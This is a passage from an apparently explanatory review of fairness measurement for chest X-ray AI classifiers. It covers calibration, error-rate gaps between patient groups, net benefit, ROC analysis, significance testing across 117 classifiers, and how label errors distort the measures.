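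Other studies pool all patients. Sourget and colleagues found that all six of their models were miscalibrated for pneumothorax. Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues (2026) ran more than 1,600 experiments on medical images for *MVC-Bench*, but they compared models, datasets and calibration methods rather than patient groups. Their results suggest that a hospital should not rely on calibration measured elsewhere. MedCLIP was more accurate on one chest X-ray dataset than on another (79% against 66%), but its ECE was also higher (29% against 24%).

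### The philosophical dispute

Measurements cannot determine whether fairness requires calibration, equal error rates or both. Long argues that calibration matters for fairness and that equal FPRs, in themselves, do not. Any decision made under uncertainty can be wrong in two ways, and the threshold reflects how bad each error is. If the errors are equally bad for members of both groups, both groups should face the same threshold, and miscalibration breaks this rule even when the stated threshold is the same.

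To show that unequal FPRs are different, Long imagines a teacher whose B grades are correct 80% of the time in each of two classes. In the first class, 20 students deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. The teacher gives 10 Bs, 2 of them wrongly. In the second, 10 students deserve an A and 20 deserve a B, and the teacher gives 20 Bs, 4 of them wrongly. The share of students deserving an A who wrongly get a B is therefore 10% in the first class and 40% in the second.

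Long argues that a student in the second class still has no reason to prefer being in the first, because the teacher would have graded the paper the same way and a B would have had the same 20% chance of being wrong. If the unequal rate gives nobody a reason to prefer the other group, then nobody has grounds to call it unfair.

Long adds that equalising FPRs can hurt a disadvantaged group. Suppose officials used COMPAS to give money to people at high risk of rearrest. Black defendants have a higher base rate, so equal FPRs would require a higher threshold for them. Some Black defendants would then get nothing while white defendants with the same risk received money.

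The philosopher Brian Hedden reached a similar conclusion about error rates. Loi and Heitz find Hedden's and Long's thought experiments persuasive, and agree that fairness cannot require equal error rates in every possible situation. They contrast this position with that of the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, who holds that unequal error rates are a problem when they imply that the relative importance of the two errors depends on a person's group. Loi and Heitz consider the positions compatible, because Hellman does not claim that fairness always requires equal rates.

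Their own answer to Hedden and Long is that the right criterion depends on how the scores affect people. They define unfairness as wrongful discrimination, which in their two examples depends on whether one group ends up worse off. In the first example, a website tells Ann and Bob how likely they are to enjoy a film. Ann's scores are calibrated and Bob's are not, so Bob watches more bad films and skips more good ones, and fairness therefore requires calibration. In the second example, a judge decides on parole, and the only harm that counts is keeping someone in prison who would not reoffend. If men and women who would not reoffend are kept in prison at equal rates, neither group is worse off, even if the judge's decisions have different predictive values for the two groups.

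The second example concerns the predictive values of yes-or-no calls. The scores behind those calls may be perfectly calibrated, with a separate threshold for each sex, so the example does not show that accidental miscalibration is harmless.

The choice of criterion also depends on whose harm one averages. Loi and Heitz average over the prisoners who would not reoffend, and acknowledge that averaging over all prisoners would lead to a different criterion. With X-rays, one could similarly average over the ill patients or over all patients X-rayed. If the FNR is 20% in two groups with base rates of 20% and 10%, the model misses 40 of every 1,000 patients in the first group and 20 in the second. Equal harm per patient X-rayed would then allow the FNR in the second group to rise to 40%. This would be hard to justify to the ill patients in that group, so averaging the harm of missed disease over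 the ill seems better.

### Applying these arguments to missed disease

Long says that analogous arguments apply to FNRs, and one of them works well. In Table 2, a calibrated score misses 45% of one group's ill patients. These patients have a score of 0.05 and would not have been flagged in the other group either. Flagging more patients with this score to close the gap would cause 19 false alarms for every additional ill patient found. If the hospital considers this worthwhile, it should also flag patients with the same score in the other group.

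The argument that equal error rates can hurt disadvantaged groups is less general. A high COMPAS score can lead to jail, but a positive call for pneumonia usually leads to care. With calibrated scores, equal FNRs usually require a lower threshold for the group with less recorded disease. For pneumothorax in MIMIC-CXR, this would mean following up Black patients at a lower risk than White patients. For a disease that is more common in Black patients, equal FNRs would instead require a higher threshold for them, which could deprive them of care.

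The comparison with the teacher is weaker still, because it assumes that the teacher would grade the same paper identically in either class, while a model may be worse at recognising the same disease in women or younger patients. An ill patient from such a group gets a lower score than they would in another group, so they have good reason to prefer being in the other group. The scores can still be calibrated, because even scores based on poor information can match the observed risk. Long accepts that people can complain about a calibrated procedure that is less accurate than it could be, and an FNR gap may be the first sign of such a procedure.

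A patient is already ill when the model reads the X-ray, whereas COMPAS predicts something that has not happened yet. This difference does not by itself make equal FNRs a requirement of fairness. The student's paper also deserves an A before the teacher reads it, and the teacher, like the hospital, has to act without knowing the truth.

A missed disease may also do more harm in one group, for instance if its members find it harder to return when their symptoms persist. Long's argument then supports a lower threshold for that group, but the right threshold would depend on the size of the harm and might not make the FNRs equal. The argument is therefore a good reason not to force FNRs to be equal, but not a reason to leave them out of a report. Calibration also offers little protection if the labels are wrong, because the scores then match the recorded diagnoses rather than the patients' true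 condition.

### Calibrated scores without useful information

A calibrated score can still be useless. In the PadChest test set that Pedersen and colleagues used, 82 of 21,770 images show a pneumothorax. A model that gave every image a score of 0.0038 would have an ECE of almost zero, but it would miss all 82 at any threshold above that score.

An uninformative score can also give groups very different FNRs. Suppose a model ignores the X-ray and gives each patient their group's base rate, 0.20 in A and 0.10 in B. It is calibrated within both groups, but at a threshold of 0.15 it flags everyone in A and nobody in B, so the FNR is 0% in A and 100% in B. Since some vision-language models give answers that depend little on the image, a report on calibration should also give each group's AUROC, which would be 0.5 for both groups in this example.

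### Net benefit

Net benefit combines both errors in one number, using the hospital's own threshold to weigh them. Long derives the underlying relation for decisions in general. If a hospital follows up patients with a risk of at least τ, it implicitly values avoiding a false alarm at τ/(1 − τ) times as much as finding an ill patient. At a threshold of 10%, this is 1/9, so finding one ill patient is worth nine false alarms. The formula is

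net benefit = (ill patients found − false alarms × τ/(1 − τ)) / all patients.

In Table 6, τ is 0.15, so each false alarm is subtracted with a weight of 0.176. The model finds 120 ill patients in A with 280 false alarms, for a net benefit of (120 − 49)/1,000 = 0.071. In B it finds 60 with 40 false alarms, for a net benefit of (60 − 7)/1,000 = 0.053. Following up nobody would give 0, and following up everyone would give −0.021. Understating B's risks therefore does as much harm as finding 18 fewer ill patients per 1,000 with no change in false alarms.

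This direct comparison works because the two groups have identical risks. Net benefit cannot exceed the base rate, so a perfect model has a net benefit of 0.20 in a group with a base rate of 20% but only 0.10 in a group with a base rate of 10%. A more useful comparison is between the options within each group, such as the original scores, recalibrated scores and following up everyone. It also shows that the uninformative score described above is no better than following up everyone in A and nobody in B.

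Researchers can calculate net benefit for a model that answers only Yes or No, because the formula needs only counts and a threshold, τ. But the result depends on the threshold they choose. Among the 1,000 invented patients, the model finds 80 of the 100 who are ill and raises 90 false alarms. At a threshold of 10%, its net benefit is 0.070, compared with 0 for following up everyone. If the hospital would instead accept up to 49 false alarms to find one ill patient, the threshold is 2%. The model's net benefit is then 0.078, compared with 0.082 for following up everyone, so the hospital would do better without the model.

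## Finding out whether a gap comes from the threshold or from the model

A model can miss more disease in one group because it is worse at distinguishing ill from healthy patients in that group, or because its scores for that group are too low for the common threshold, as in Table 6. A hospital can compensate for low scores by lowering the group's threshold, but it needs a better model or better images if the model distinguishes the patients poorly. The size of the FNR gap does not show which problem the hospital has.

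### Groups that share an ROC curve

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows every trade-off between missed disease and false alarms that a set of scores allows. Researchers plot the share of ill patients found (1 − FNR) against the FPR at each possible threshold and join the points. A lower threshold gives a point further up and to the right. AUROC is the area under this curve.

Table 7 compares three invented groups at a common threshold of 0.75. The scores are not probabilities. In each group, they follow one normal distribution among the ill and another among the healthy, both with a standard deviation of 1.

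Table 7. Lower scores and poorer ranking

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of the healthy | 0 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Average score of the ill | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.25 |
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| FNR | 23% | 40% | 31% |
| FPR | 23% | 11% | 31% |

Groups A and B have the same ROC curve, because every score in B is 0.5 lower than in A. The common threshold corresponds to a different point on that curve for each group, and lowering B's threshold to 0.25 would give it the same error rates as A. No threshold can match A's error rates in C, because the scores of ill and healthy patients are more similar there. Raising C's threshold to 1.0 would reduce its FPR to 23%, but its FNR would rise to 40%.

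Compared with group A, group B has more missed disease and fewer false alarms, while group C has more of both. This suggests a check that doesn't require the model's scores. An ROC curve never slopes downward, so if one group has both a higher FNR and a higher FPR than another, the two cannot share a curve. If one group has a higher FNR and the other has a higher FPR, they may or may not share a curve. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found this second pattern in 2021, as did Yang and colleagues with CheXzero.

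Youden's J (1 − FNR − FPR) is a less reliable guide because it differs between A (0.55) and B (0.49), although the model ranks patients equally well in both.

### Unequal error rates under one sound threshold

Even if a gap arises at the threshold, the threshold may not be wrong. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) explains this problem, called inframarginality. Whether a hospital holds two groups to the same standard depends on how it treats patients whose risk is close to the threshold. Error rates also count patients whose risk is far from the threshold, so they depend on how risk is spread within each group.

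In Table 8, each group has 1,000 patients and a base rate of 10%. The model predicts every patient's risk exactly, and the hospital follows up everyone with a risk of at least 15%.

Table 8. The same base rate and the same threshold

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients below the threshold | 900 with a 4% risk | 800 with an 8% risk |
| Patients above the threshold | 100 with a 64% risk | 200 with an 18% risk |
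| Ill, not followed up | 36 of 100 | 64 of 100 |
| FNR | 36% | 64% |
| FPR | 4% | 18% |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.59 |

The hospital treats patients with the same risk in the same way, yet it misses far more of the ill patients in B. Risks in B are close to the average because the model gets less information from the images about who is ill. A better model might extract more, or the images might contain less information. AUROC therefore also depends on the spread of risk, although Corbett-Davies and Goel consider it a reasonable, if imperfect, measure of how well a model predicts.

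Different base rates can also cause a gap between groups with the same AUROC. Suppose a model separates ill from healthy patients in two groups as well as it does in group A of Table 7, but 20% of the first group and 10% of the second are ill. If the scores are calibrated, they will be lower in the second group. At a threshold of 15%, the hospital would miss 16% of the ill patients in the first group and 33% in the second, with an AUROC of 0.86 in both. The ROC curves would look the same if the second group's scores were lower because the model understated that group's risk, as in Table 6, so the hospital has to check calibration near the threshold to tell these cases apart.

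Equal rates can also hide unequal treatment. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) gives an example in which police search drivers in a blue group once their risk reaches 25%, but drivers in a red group only at 30%. The share of drivers searched and the share of searches that find something both suggest discrimination against the red group, even though the lower threshold disadvantages the blue group. With X-rays, the corresponding figures are the share of patients called positive and the PPV.

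A lower error rate also does not prove better prediction. Corbett-Davies and Goel took risk scores for Black defendants from the COMPAS data and blurred them by replacing the scores of low-risk and high-risk people with their average. This lowered the FPR, which matched that of white defendants once the AUROC had fallen to 0.57, barely better than guessing. Worse prediction thus equalized the FPRs, contrary to the argument by Hardt and colleagues that requiring equal error rates rewards better prediction.

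### Testing whether a gap exceeds chance

Before looking for the cause of a gap, researchers need to know whether it is larger than chance would produce. They often report the difference between the highest and lowest group rates. This difference can never be negative, so sampling error tends to inflate it. If four groups each have a true FNR of 20% and 50 ill patients, the expected gap between the best and worst is about 12 percentage points. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that many common measures of disparity have this flaw. When they corrected for it in one real dataset, differences that had looked statistically significant no longer were.

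Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, use a procedure that deals with this and with repeated images of the same patient. For one model, one hospital and one measure, it works as follows:

1. Calculate the measure in each group and subtract the lowest value from the highest. This is the observed gap.
2. Draw patients at random with replacement until the sample is as large as the original test set. Include all of a patient's images each time that patient is drawn.
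3. Recalculate the measure in each group and subtract the group's original value. The differences that remain are due to sampling.
4. Subtract the lowest of these differences from the highest. This gives one gap of the size that chance produces when the groups are truly equal.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 1,000 times and count how often the chance gap is at least as large as the observed gap.

For example, suppose the FNR is 20% in one group and 30% in another, and a resample gives 23% and 28%. The rates change by +3 and −2 points, so the chance gap is 5 points, compared with an observed gap of 10. If 40 of 1,000 resamples gave a chance gap of 10 points or more, the p-value would be (1 + 40)/(1 + 1,000), or 0.041.

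The report should give the average gap that chance alone would produce next to the observed gap. Subtracting the chance gap from the observed one gives a rough estimate of the excess, but it can subtract too much when the groups really differ, because chance then has less influence on which group comes out highest or lowest.

Resampling images instead of patients would make the test mistake chance differences for gaps far too often, because X-rays of the same patient are not independent. Lotfinia and colleagues showed this by shuffling the recorded race among patients, which leaves only chance differences between the groups. A sound test at the 5% level should then find a gap about 5% of the time. Resampling patients found an FPR gap in 5% of tests, but a method that treated every image as independent found one in 52%. The figures were 6.5% and 21% for sensitivity, and 6% and 13% for AUROC.

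Testing many models, findings or groups can also produce significant results by chance. If no gap exists, 117 tests at the 5% level will still produce about six. Lotfinia and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which ranks m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank k whose p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m. The results ranked 1 to k count as significant. The correction is meant to keep the expected share of false positives among the significant results at or below 5%.

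Sutariya and Petersen (2025) use the stricter Holm–Bonferroni correction in *meval*, a free software toolbox for comparing patient groups. This correction limits the chance of even one false finding. The toolbox also reduces the number of tests by comparing each group only with patients who differ from it on every attribute. For example, it compares women under 25 with men aged 25 or over. For 40 groups, this takes 40 tests, whereas comparing every pair would take 780. Sutariya and Petersen warn against choosing which groups to test after seeing the results.

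Each hospital also needs its own analysis. When Lotfinia and colleagues pooled data from their hospitals, the AUROC differed significantly by race in 40 of 117 models, but no model showed a significant difference within either of the two hospitals that record race. All the Hispanic patients in the test data came from MIMIC-CXR and most of the Asian patients came from CheXpert, so the pooled comparison partly measured a difference between hospitals.

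### Race gaps in 117 classifiers

Studies of single models had already suggested that gaps by race come mainly from the threshold. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) trained a DenseNet-121, the type of network used in the 2021 study, and set one threshold that gave an overall FPR of 20%. For pleural effusion in MIMIC-CXR, the network separated patients with and without the condition slightly better among Black patients (AUROC 0.91) than among White patients (0.89). But at that threshold it missed 21% of effusions in Black patients and 16% in White patients, while its FPR was 15% for Black patients and 22% for White patients. Glocker and colleagues conclude that most such shifts in error rates mean the model performs differently for a group, not worse, but that the clinical consequences may still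 be important.

Sutariya and Petersen found a similar pattern with only one X-ray per patient. In their MIMIC-CXR test set of 1,757 images, the rate at which a DenseNet-121 wrongly classified ill patients as healthy differed significantly by race, but its AUROC did not.

Lotfinia and colleagues tested whether this holds more generally, using nine publicly available image encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. Three had learned from pairs of images and text, as CheXzero did. They left the encoders unchanged and trained a logistic regression classifier on each encoder's output for each of 13 findings, which gave 117 classifiers. They set each classifier's threshold to find 80% of positive images in the validation data, and used that threshold for every group and hospital. Table 9 gives the results by race.

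Table 9. Gaps between racial groups in 117 classifiers

| | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers with a significant gap in AUROC | 0 | 0 |
| Median gap in AUROC | 0.060 | 0.034 |
| Median gap in AUROC expected by chance | 0.046 | 0.033 |
| Classifiers with a significant gap in sensitivity | 0 | 0 |
| Classifiers with a significant gap in FPR | 107 | 54 |
| Median gap in FPR | 12 points | 6 points |
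| Median gap in FPR expected by chance | 4 points | 3 points |

In the typical MIMIC-CXR classifier, the false alarm rate among images without the finding was 12 percentage points higher in the worst group than in the best. That is about three times the gap expected by chance. The evidence from CheXpert is weaker because fewer than half the classifiers had a significant gap, and the median gap was only twice what chance would produce.

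The group with the lowest FPR often also had the most missed findings. In MIMIC-CXR, this happened for 60 of the 117 classifiers, compared with about 29 expected if the two rankings were unrelated. In CheXpert, it happened for 48, compared with 39 expected. The group with the lowest FPR was most often Hispanic patients in MIMIC-CXR and Black patients in CheXpert.

Among MIMIC-CXR patients under 40, the classifiers' median FNR was 50% for Hispanic patients and 30% for White patients. Their median false positive rate was 13% for Hispanic patients and 28% for White patients. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spreads, as in Table 7, these figures correspond to AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.78, so the two groups lie on almost the same ROC curve. This is only a rough check, because the figures are medians across classifiers for 13 different findings.

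Changing the encoder did not remove the gap. Lotfinia and colleagues trained 22 more encoders in different ways, including on equal numbers of images from each racial group and on reports without words for race, sex or age. They also tested an untrained encoder with random weights. The median gap in FPR within hospitals was 9.2 points for the original nine encoders, 9.6 points with racially balanced data, 9.2 points without demographic words and 9.3 points with the untrained encoder. Balancing an encoder's training data is therefore unlikely to fix a gap of this kind, although they did not test whether changing the threshold would.

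They also applied a version of their test to published results. For chest X-rays, 16 of 21 reported gaps in sensitivity or FPR were significant after adjusting for repeated images. One was the 2021 study's 12.2-point underdiagnosis gap between groups defined by race and sex in MIMIC-CXR. Chance would produce a gap of about 3.6 points in that comparison.

#### Age and sex

Ranking, measured by AUROC, also differed by age. Within hospitals, AUROC differed significantly between age groups in 64 of the 117 classifiers, and FPR did in 116. The age gaps in earlier studies, which were the largest and most consistent, may therefore come partly from the model or the images, and no choice of thresholds would remove that part.

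Differences by sex usually followed the same pattern as those by race. The FPR differed significantly between women and men in 93 of 117 classifiers in MIMIC-CXR and 55 in CheXpert, but the AUROC differed significantly in none. In PadChest, however, the AUROC differed significantly in 8 of 54 classifiers. Seven of these detected an enlarged heart and had a higher AUROC for women than for men.

Models can also rank women's X-rays less accurately than men's. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* tested ten models on data from an independent UK hospital source. Five had significantly different AUROCs for women and men, and the models generally had lower AUROCs for women and missed a greater share of their COVID-19 cases. A hospital should therefore check the cause of the gap for each finding and each group rather than assume it is always the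 threshold.

### What the 117 classifiers leave open

Lotfinia and colleagues stress that a non-significant difference is not evidence of equality. In MIMIC-CXR, a gap in AUROC typically had to exceed 0.082 to be significant, even before the correction for multiple tests. A gap of that size could matter a great deal. If scores are normally distributed with equal spreads and both groups have an FPR of 20%, a group with an AUROC of 0.78 has an FNR of 40%, compared with 25% for a group with an AUROC of 0.86.

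They also measured how often the test detects a real difference, by adding random noise to the scores of one group. The test detected the difference only 25% of the time when the noise produced a median AUROC gap of 0.042, and 64% of the time when the median gap was 0.078. Both rates are from before the correction for multiple tests, which makes detection harder. With 1,000 resamples, no p-value can be lower than about 0.001, and the correction covered 416 classifiers. At least nine classifiers therefore needed very small p-values before any could count as significant, so the test could not have confirmed an isolated gap in one or two classifiers.

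The lack of significant gaps in sensitivity is even weaker evidence of equality. Sensitivity, and therefore the FNR, depends only on images with the finding, and most findings are uncommon. The test data included 2,180 images from Hispanic patients. If 3% of them showed a pneumothorax, the FNR would depend on about 65 images and the FPR on about 2,115. Even if every image were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 10 percentage points for an FNR of 20% and 2 percentage points for an FPR of 20%.

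The rate of missed disease, which matters most for underdiagnosis, is therefore the least precisely estimated. The FPR offers indirect evidence, because if two groups share an ROC curve, the group with the lower FPR must have at least as high a rate of missed disease. However, this argument assumes that the model ranks cases equally well in both groups, which the study could not establish.

The results also apply only to simple classifiers with a threshold chosen to find 80% of positive images. Lotfinia and colleagues did not test models that answer in text, models whose encoders had been retrained for the task, or thresholds that hospitals actually use. Two of the nine encoders had been trained on many of the test images, but leaving these two out did not change the result for race.

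### A foundation model with both kinds of gap

*Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, an earlier study from Glocker's group, shows why it helps to look at AUROC and both error rates together. The researchers used CheXpert to test classifiers built on a foundation model that had been trained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays, mostly from India. They set a threshold that gave an overall FPR of 20% and resampled the test set to balance race, age and disease frequency. They report that, compared with the average across groups, performance fell by 10.7% to 11.6% for Black patients with pleural effusion and by 6.8% to 7.8% for women on "no finding". They conclude that the model may be unsafe for clinical use.

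These percentages are relative changes in Youden's J, which can fall even when the model ranks patients equally well in each group. Readers can check the cause in Table 10 of the study's supplement, which shows the results by race for the simplest of the study's three classifiers.

Table 10. Ranking and error rates of a classifier built on the foundation model

| Finding | Group | AUROC | FNR | FPR |
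|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | White | 0.84 | 27% | 21% |
| Pleural effusion | Black | 0.81 | 38% | 17% |
| Enlarged heart | White | 0.80 | 39% | 17% |
| Enlarged heart | Black | 0.80 | 31% | 25% |
| Pneumothorax | White | 0.81 | 33% | 22% |
| Pneumothorax | Black | 0.83 | 31% | 16% |

For an enlarged heart, AUROC is the same for Black and White patients, but White patients have more missed disease and Black patients have more false alarms, so the gap comes from the threshold. For pneumothorax, Black patients have both fewer misses and fewer false alarms, because the model is better at ranking those with the disease above those without it.

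For pleural effusion, the gap comes from both the threshold and the model. If scores are normally distributed with equal spreads, giving Black patients a separate threshold that raises their FPR to the 21% seen in White patients would lower their FNR from 38% to about 33%, still well above the 27% for White patients. About half of the gap in missed disease therefore comes from the threshold and half from how the model ranks patients.

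The difference in ranking is probably real. The largest AUROC gap between racial groups for effusion was 0.04, between Asian and Black patients. Lotfinia and colleagues estimate that chance would produce a gap of about 0.01 in the original version of this test set. But the published confidence intervals are too narrow, because balancing the test set by race repeated images from the smaller groups without adding patients. For the comparison model, DenseNet-121, this narrowed the interval for Black patients' AUROC from 0.85–0.88 to 0.84–0.85.

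The study provides good evidence that its classifiers performed worse for women on "no finding", but little evidence of the underdiagnosis its headline suggests. For this label, the FPR is the rate of missed disease. It was 21% for women and 19% for men with the simplest classifier, and 20% for both with the other two. The difference in false alarms was larger, with the simplest classifier giving them for 24% of healthy women and 18% of healthy men.

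### Applying the test to models that answer in text

A model that answers only Yes or No gives each group a single point instead of an ROC curve. Researchers can still test whether its error rates differ between groups by more than chance. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* tests this by shuffling group labels across cases 1,000 times and comparing the observed difference with the shuffled ones. If patients contribute more than one case, all of a patient's cases should get the same shuffled label, for the same reason that Lotfinia and colleagues resample patients rather than images.

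Finding the cause of a gap is harder with a single point per group. If a group has more misses and more false alarms, the model must separate that group's ill and healthy patients less well at that point. If it has more misses but fewer false alarms, researchers need the curves to find the cause, and drawing them requires the probabilities of Yes and No. When a provider hides these probabilities, researchers could get a few more points for each group by rewording the question, since Kale and Bajwa found that rewording can act much like changing the threshold. This would be only a rough substitute, because a new wording may also change how well the model ranks patients.

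## Checking the labels and the mix of patients in the test set

All the measures so far compare the model's predictions with a recorded diagnosis, which can be wrong. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) reproduces a MIMIC-CXR report that the labelling program recorded as pneumonia, although the report concludes "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia". The test would count a model's correct finding of no pneumonia on this X-ray as a missed case.

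Such errors are common. A radiologist working with Zhang and colleagues read 1,200 MIMIC-CXR reports the program had labelled "no finding" and agreed with only 64.1% of the labels. Accuracy did not differ significantly by sex or ethnicity, but it was lowest for patients over 80 and highest for those aged 18 to 40. The radiologist saw the reports without the images, so this check could reveal the program's mistakes but not diseases the original radiologist had missed.

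### Three ways groups differ in a dataset

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, responded to the 2021 study by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues. They describe three differences between groups that can affect its results:

- Population shift is a difference in who is in the dataset, such as a lower average age in one group.
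- Prevalence shift is a difference in how common each disease is.
- Annotation shift, or label bias, means that recorded diagnoses are wrong more often in one group than in another.

Age and disease frequency are closely linked in CheXpert. Among women over 40, 7% of White patients and 9% of Asian and Black patients are labelled "no finding". Among women under 40, the figures are 15% for White, 14% for Asian and 21% for Black patients. A model trained on these data may therefore give young patients lower disease scores and miss more of their disease if everyone has the same threshold. Bernhardt and colleagues expect this to explain part of the 2021 gaps, which were mainly in young patients.

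Developers can correct for population or prevalence shift by reweighting the training data or adjusting the thresholds, because the same shadow on an X-ray can still mean the same disease in every group. With label bias, that shadow may be labelled as disease in one group and as "no finding" in another. Bernhardt and colleagues consider relabelling the most effective remedy, and perhaps the only one.

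### How hidden disease changes each measure

Suppose 1,000 of a group's 5,000 patients are ill, but the hospital records 200 of them as healthy. The model finds 600 of the 800 recorded cases and none of the 200 unrecorded ones. The measured FNR is 200/800, or 25%, but the true FNR is 400/1,000, or 40%.

The size of the error depends on how many hidden cases the model finds. Table 11 compares this model with one that finds 150 of the 200 hidden cases, the same 75% as among the recorded cases. Both models flag 400 of the 4,000 healthy patients.

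Table 11. Measured and true values when the records omit 200 of 1,000 ill patients

| | Finds no hidden cases: measured | Finds no hidden cases: true | Finds 150 hidden cases: measured | Finds 150 hidden cases: true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 16% | 20% | 16% | 20% |
| FNR | 25% | 40% | 25% | 25% |
| FPR | 9.5% | 10% | 13% | 10% |
| PPV | 60% | 60% | 52% | 65% |
| False omission rate | 5% | 10% | 5.2% | 6.5% |

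If the model finds no hidden cases, its measured PPV is correct, but its negative calls are wrong twice as often as they appear to be. If it finds 150 of them, the measured FNR is correct, but the measured PPV is too low because 150 correct calls are recorded as false alarms.

Checking calibration does not reveal the problem. Suppose the model that finds no hidden cases gives a score of 0.05 to everyone it calls negative. The records show that 5% of these patients are ill, but the true figure is 10%. If the labels are accurate in another group, a score of 0.05 means a 5% risk there. The scores would then look calibrated within both groups but understate the risk in one. Recalibrating them on the same labels would not help.

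Which case is more realistic depends on why the labels are wrong. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) found that when every recorded case is real but some cases go unrecorded, the measured FNR is correct if, within each group, the chance that a case goes unrecorded does not depend on the data the model uses. A program that misreads a sentence about a large effusion may cause errors of roughly this kind. But a faint nodule that a radiologist overlooks will probably be hard for the model to detect too, so the true FNR is likely to be higher than the measured one.

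Without any assumption about which cases are hidden, one can still calculate limits. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, derive them for records that omit cases but never invent them. If the records show M missed and F found cases, and H more are hidden, then

M/(M + F + H) ≤ true FNR ≤ (M + H)/(M + F + H).

In the example, M is 200, F is 600 and H is 200, so the true FNR lies between 20% and 40%. It is 20% if the model finds every hidden case.

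Label errors also affect AUROC, which the previous section used to find the cause of a gap. In the COMPAS data, AUROC for white defendants was about 0.69. Fogliato and colleagues calculate that if another 5% of these defendants had reoffended without being arrested, the true AUROC could be from 0.63 to 0.76.

### Apparent base rates and the impossibility theorems

Suppose a second group also has 5,000 patients, of whom 1,000 are ill, but the hospital records all of them correctly. For this group, the model's FNR is 25% and its FPR is 10%. If the model finds 150 of the first group's hidden cases, its true performance is the same in both groups.

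The two groups have equal base rates, but the records show base rates of 16% in the first and 20% in the second, FPRs of 13% and 10%, and PPVs of 52% and 65%. Correcting the labels would remove all these differences. Because the recorded figures satisfy Chouldechova's equation, however, an analyst could conclude that unequal base rates make the differences unavoidable. If the model instead finds none of the hidden cases, the recorded FNR is 25% in both groups, while the true FNR in the first group is 40%.

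Fogliato and colleagues tested a similar appeal to base rates in the COMPAS debate. They assumed that white defendants' true reoffense rate equaled the recorded rate for Black defendants. The gaps between the groups did not disappear under this assumption, and in most of the scenarios they considered, the gaps were larger than the measured ones.

Recorded base rates for chest X-rays are uncertain too. If 36% of "no finding" labels in MIMIC-CXR were wrong in every age group and all disease labels were right, the share of images showing disease would be 60% instead of 37% for patients aged 18 to 40, and 85% instead of 77% for those over 80. This is only an illustration, because the labels were more accurate for younger patients, but the true base rates could differ much less than the recorded ones.

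### The 2022 exchange over the underdiagnosis study

Bernhardt and colleagues' main objection is to the test labels. The 2021 study split each dataset at random, so the training and test labels contain the same kinds of error. If doctors underdiagnose one group and a model learns to do the same, its predictions match the test labels and it may look fair. A model that correctly finds the missed disease may look unfair because it disagrees with those labels.

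They also see a contradiction in blaming biased training labels for the gaps. Anyone who takes the measured gaps at face value must assume that the test labels are largely correct. The training labels come from the same source, so they should be largely correct too.

This is a strong objection to the claim that the networks learned to underdiagnose from biased labels. But a gap in missed disease can have other causes, such as a threshold that is too high for young patients' scores. In that case, the gap could be real even if every label were correct.

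The argument that a fair model can look unfair also applies more directly to false alarms than to missed disease. If doctors have underdiagnosed a group, some of its sick patients are recorded as healthy. When a model correctly flags these patients, its measured FPR rises, but its measured FNR does not. In the 2021 study, the groups with more missed disease had fewer false alarms, not more.

Label errors can make a fair model appear to miss more disease, usually because the records list healthy patients as ill, as in the pneumonia report. Suppose the records list 1,000 patients as ill, but 200 of them are healthy. The model finds 640 of the 800 who are really ill and clears 180 of the 200 who are healthy. Its true FNR is 20%, but its measured FNR is 34% because the 180 healthy patients it cleared are counted as missed cases.

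In a second comment, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (2022), Mukherjee, Shen and Liu discussed the mix of patients. They argued that researchers must account for confounding factors before attributing a difference to a group. These are factors, possibly including age, that differ between the groups and also affect the model's errors. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues replied to both comments the same year. Some of them had already warned in *CheXclusion* (2020) that labels extracted from reports are at best "silver" and that errors in these labels could compound other biases.

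The 2021 study shows that its networks classified patients with recorded disease as healthy more often in some groups than in others. Bernhardt and colleagues show that this result does not identify the cause, and that the true gap could differ from the measured one. They do not claim that the networks are fair. Experiments are needed to test whether confounding factors explain the gap, and a later study from Glocker's group provides some.

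### Swapping the training data and rebalancing the test data

Glocker and colleagues trained one network on CheXpert and another on MIMIC-CXR, then tested each on both datasets. The gap in missed disease between Black and White patients hardly differed between the two networks, though it should have if a network had learned its bias from one hospital's data. With either network, the rate of missed disease, measured with the "no finding" label, was 25% for Black patients and 19% for White patients in the MIMIC-CXR test set, and 23% and 20% in the CheXpert test set.

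Glocker and colleagues therefore suggest that the cause may be the mix of patients in the test sets rather than bias in the model. But the same program labelled both training sets, and in both the Black patients are younger on average than the White patients, so the networks could have learned the same bias from either set.

The second experiment is more informative. Glocker and colleagues drew images from each test set at random, with repeats, so that the racial groups had equal numbers of images and similar ages and disease frequencies. Table 12 shows the rate of missed disease before and after this rebalancing.

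Table 12. Missed disease in original and rebalanced test sets

| Label and dataset | Black patients, original | White patients, original | Black patients, rebalanced | White patients, rebalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No finding", CheXpert | 23% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| "No finding", MIMIC-CXR | 25% | 19% | 21% | 20% |
| Pleural effusion, CheXpert | 29% | 23% | 28% | 22% |
| Pleural effusion, MIMIC-CXR | 21% | 16% | 20% | 15% |

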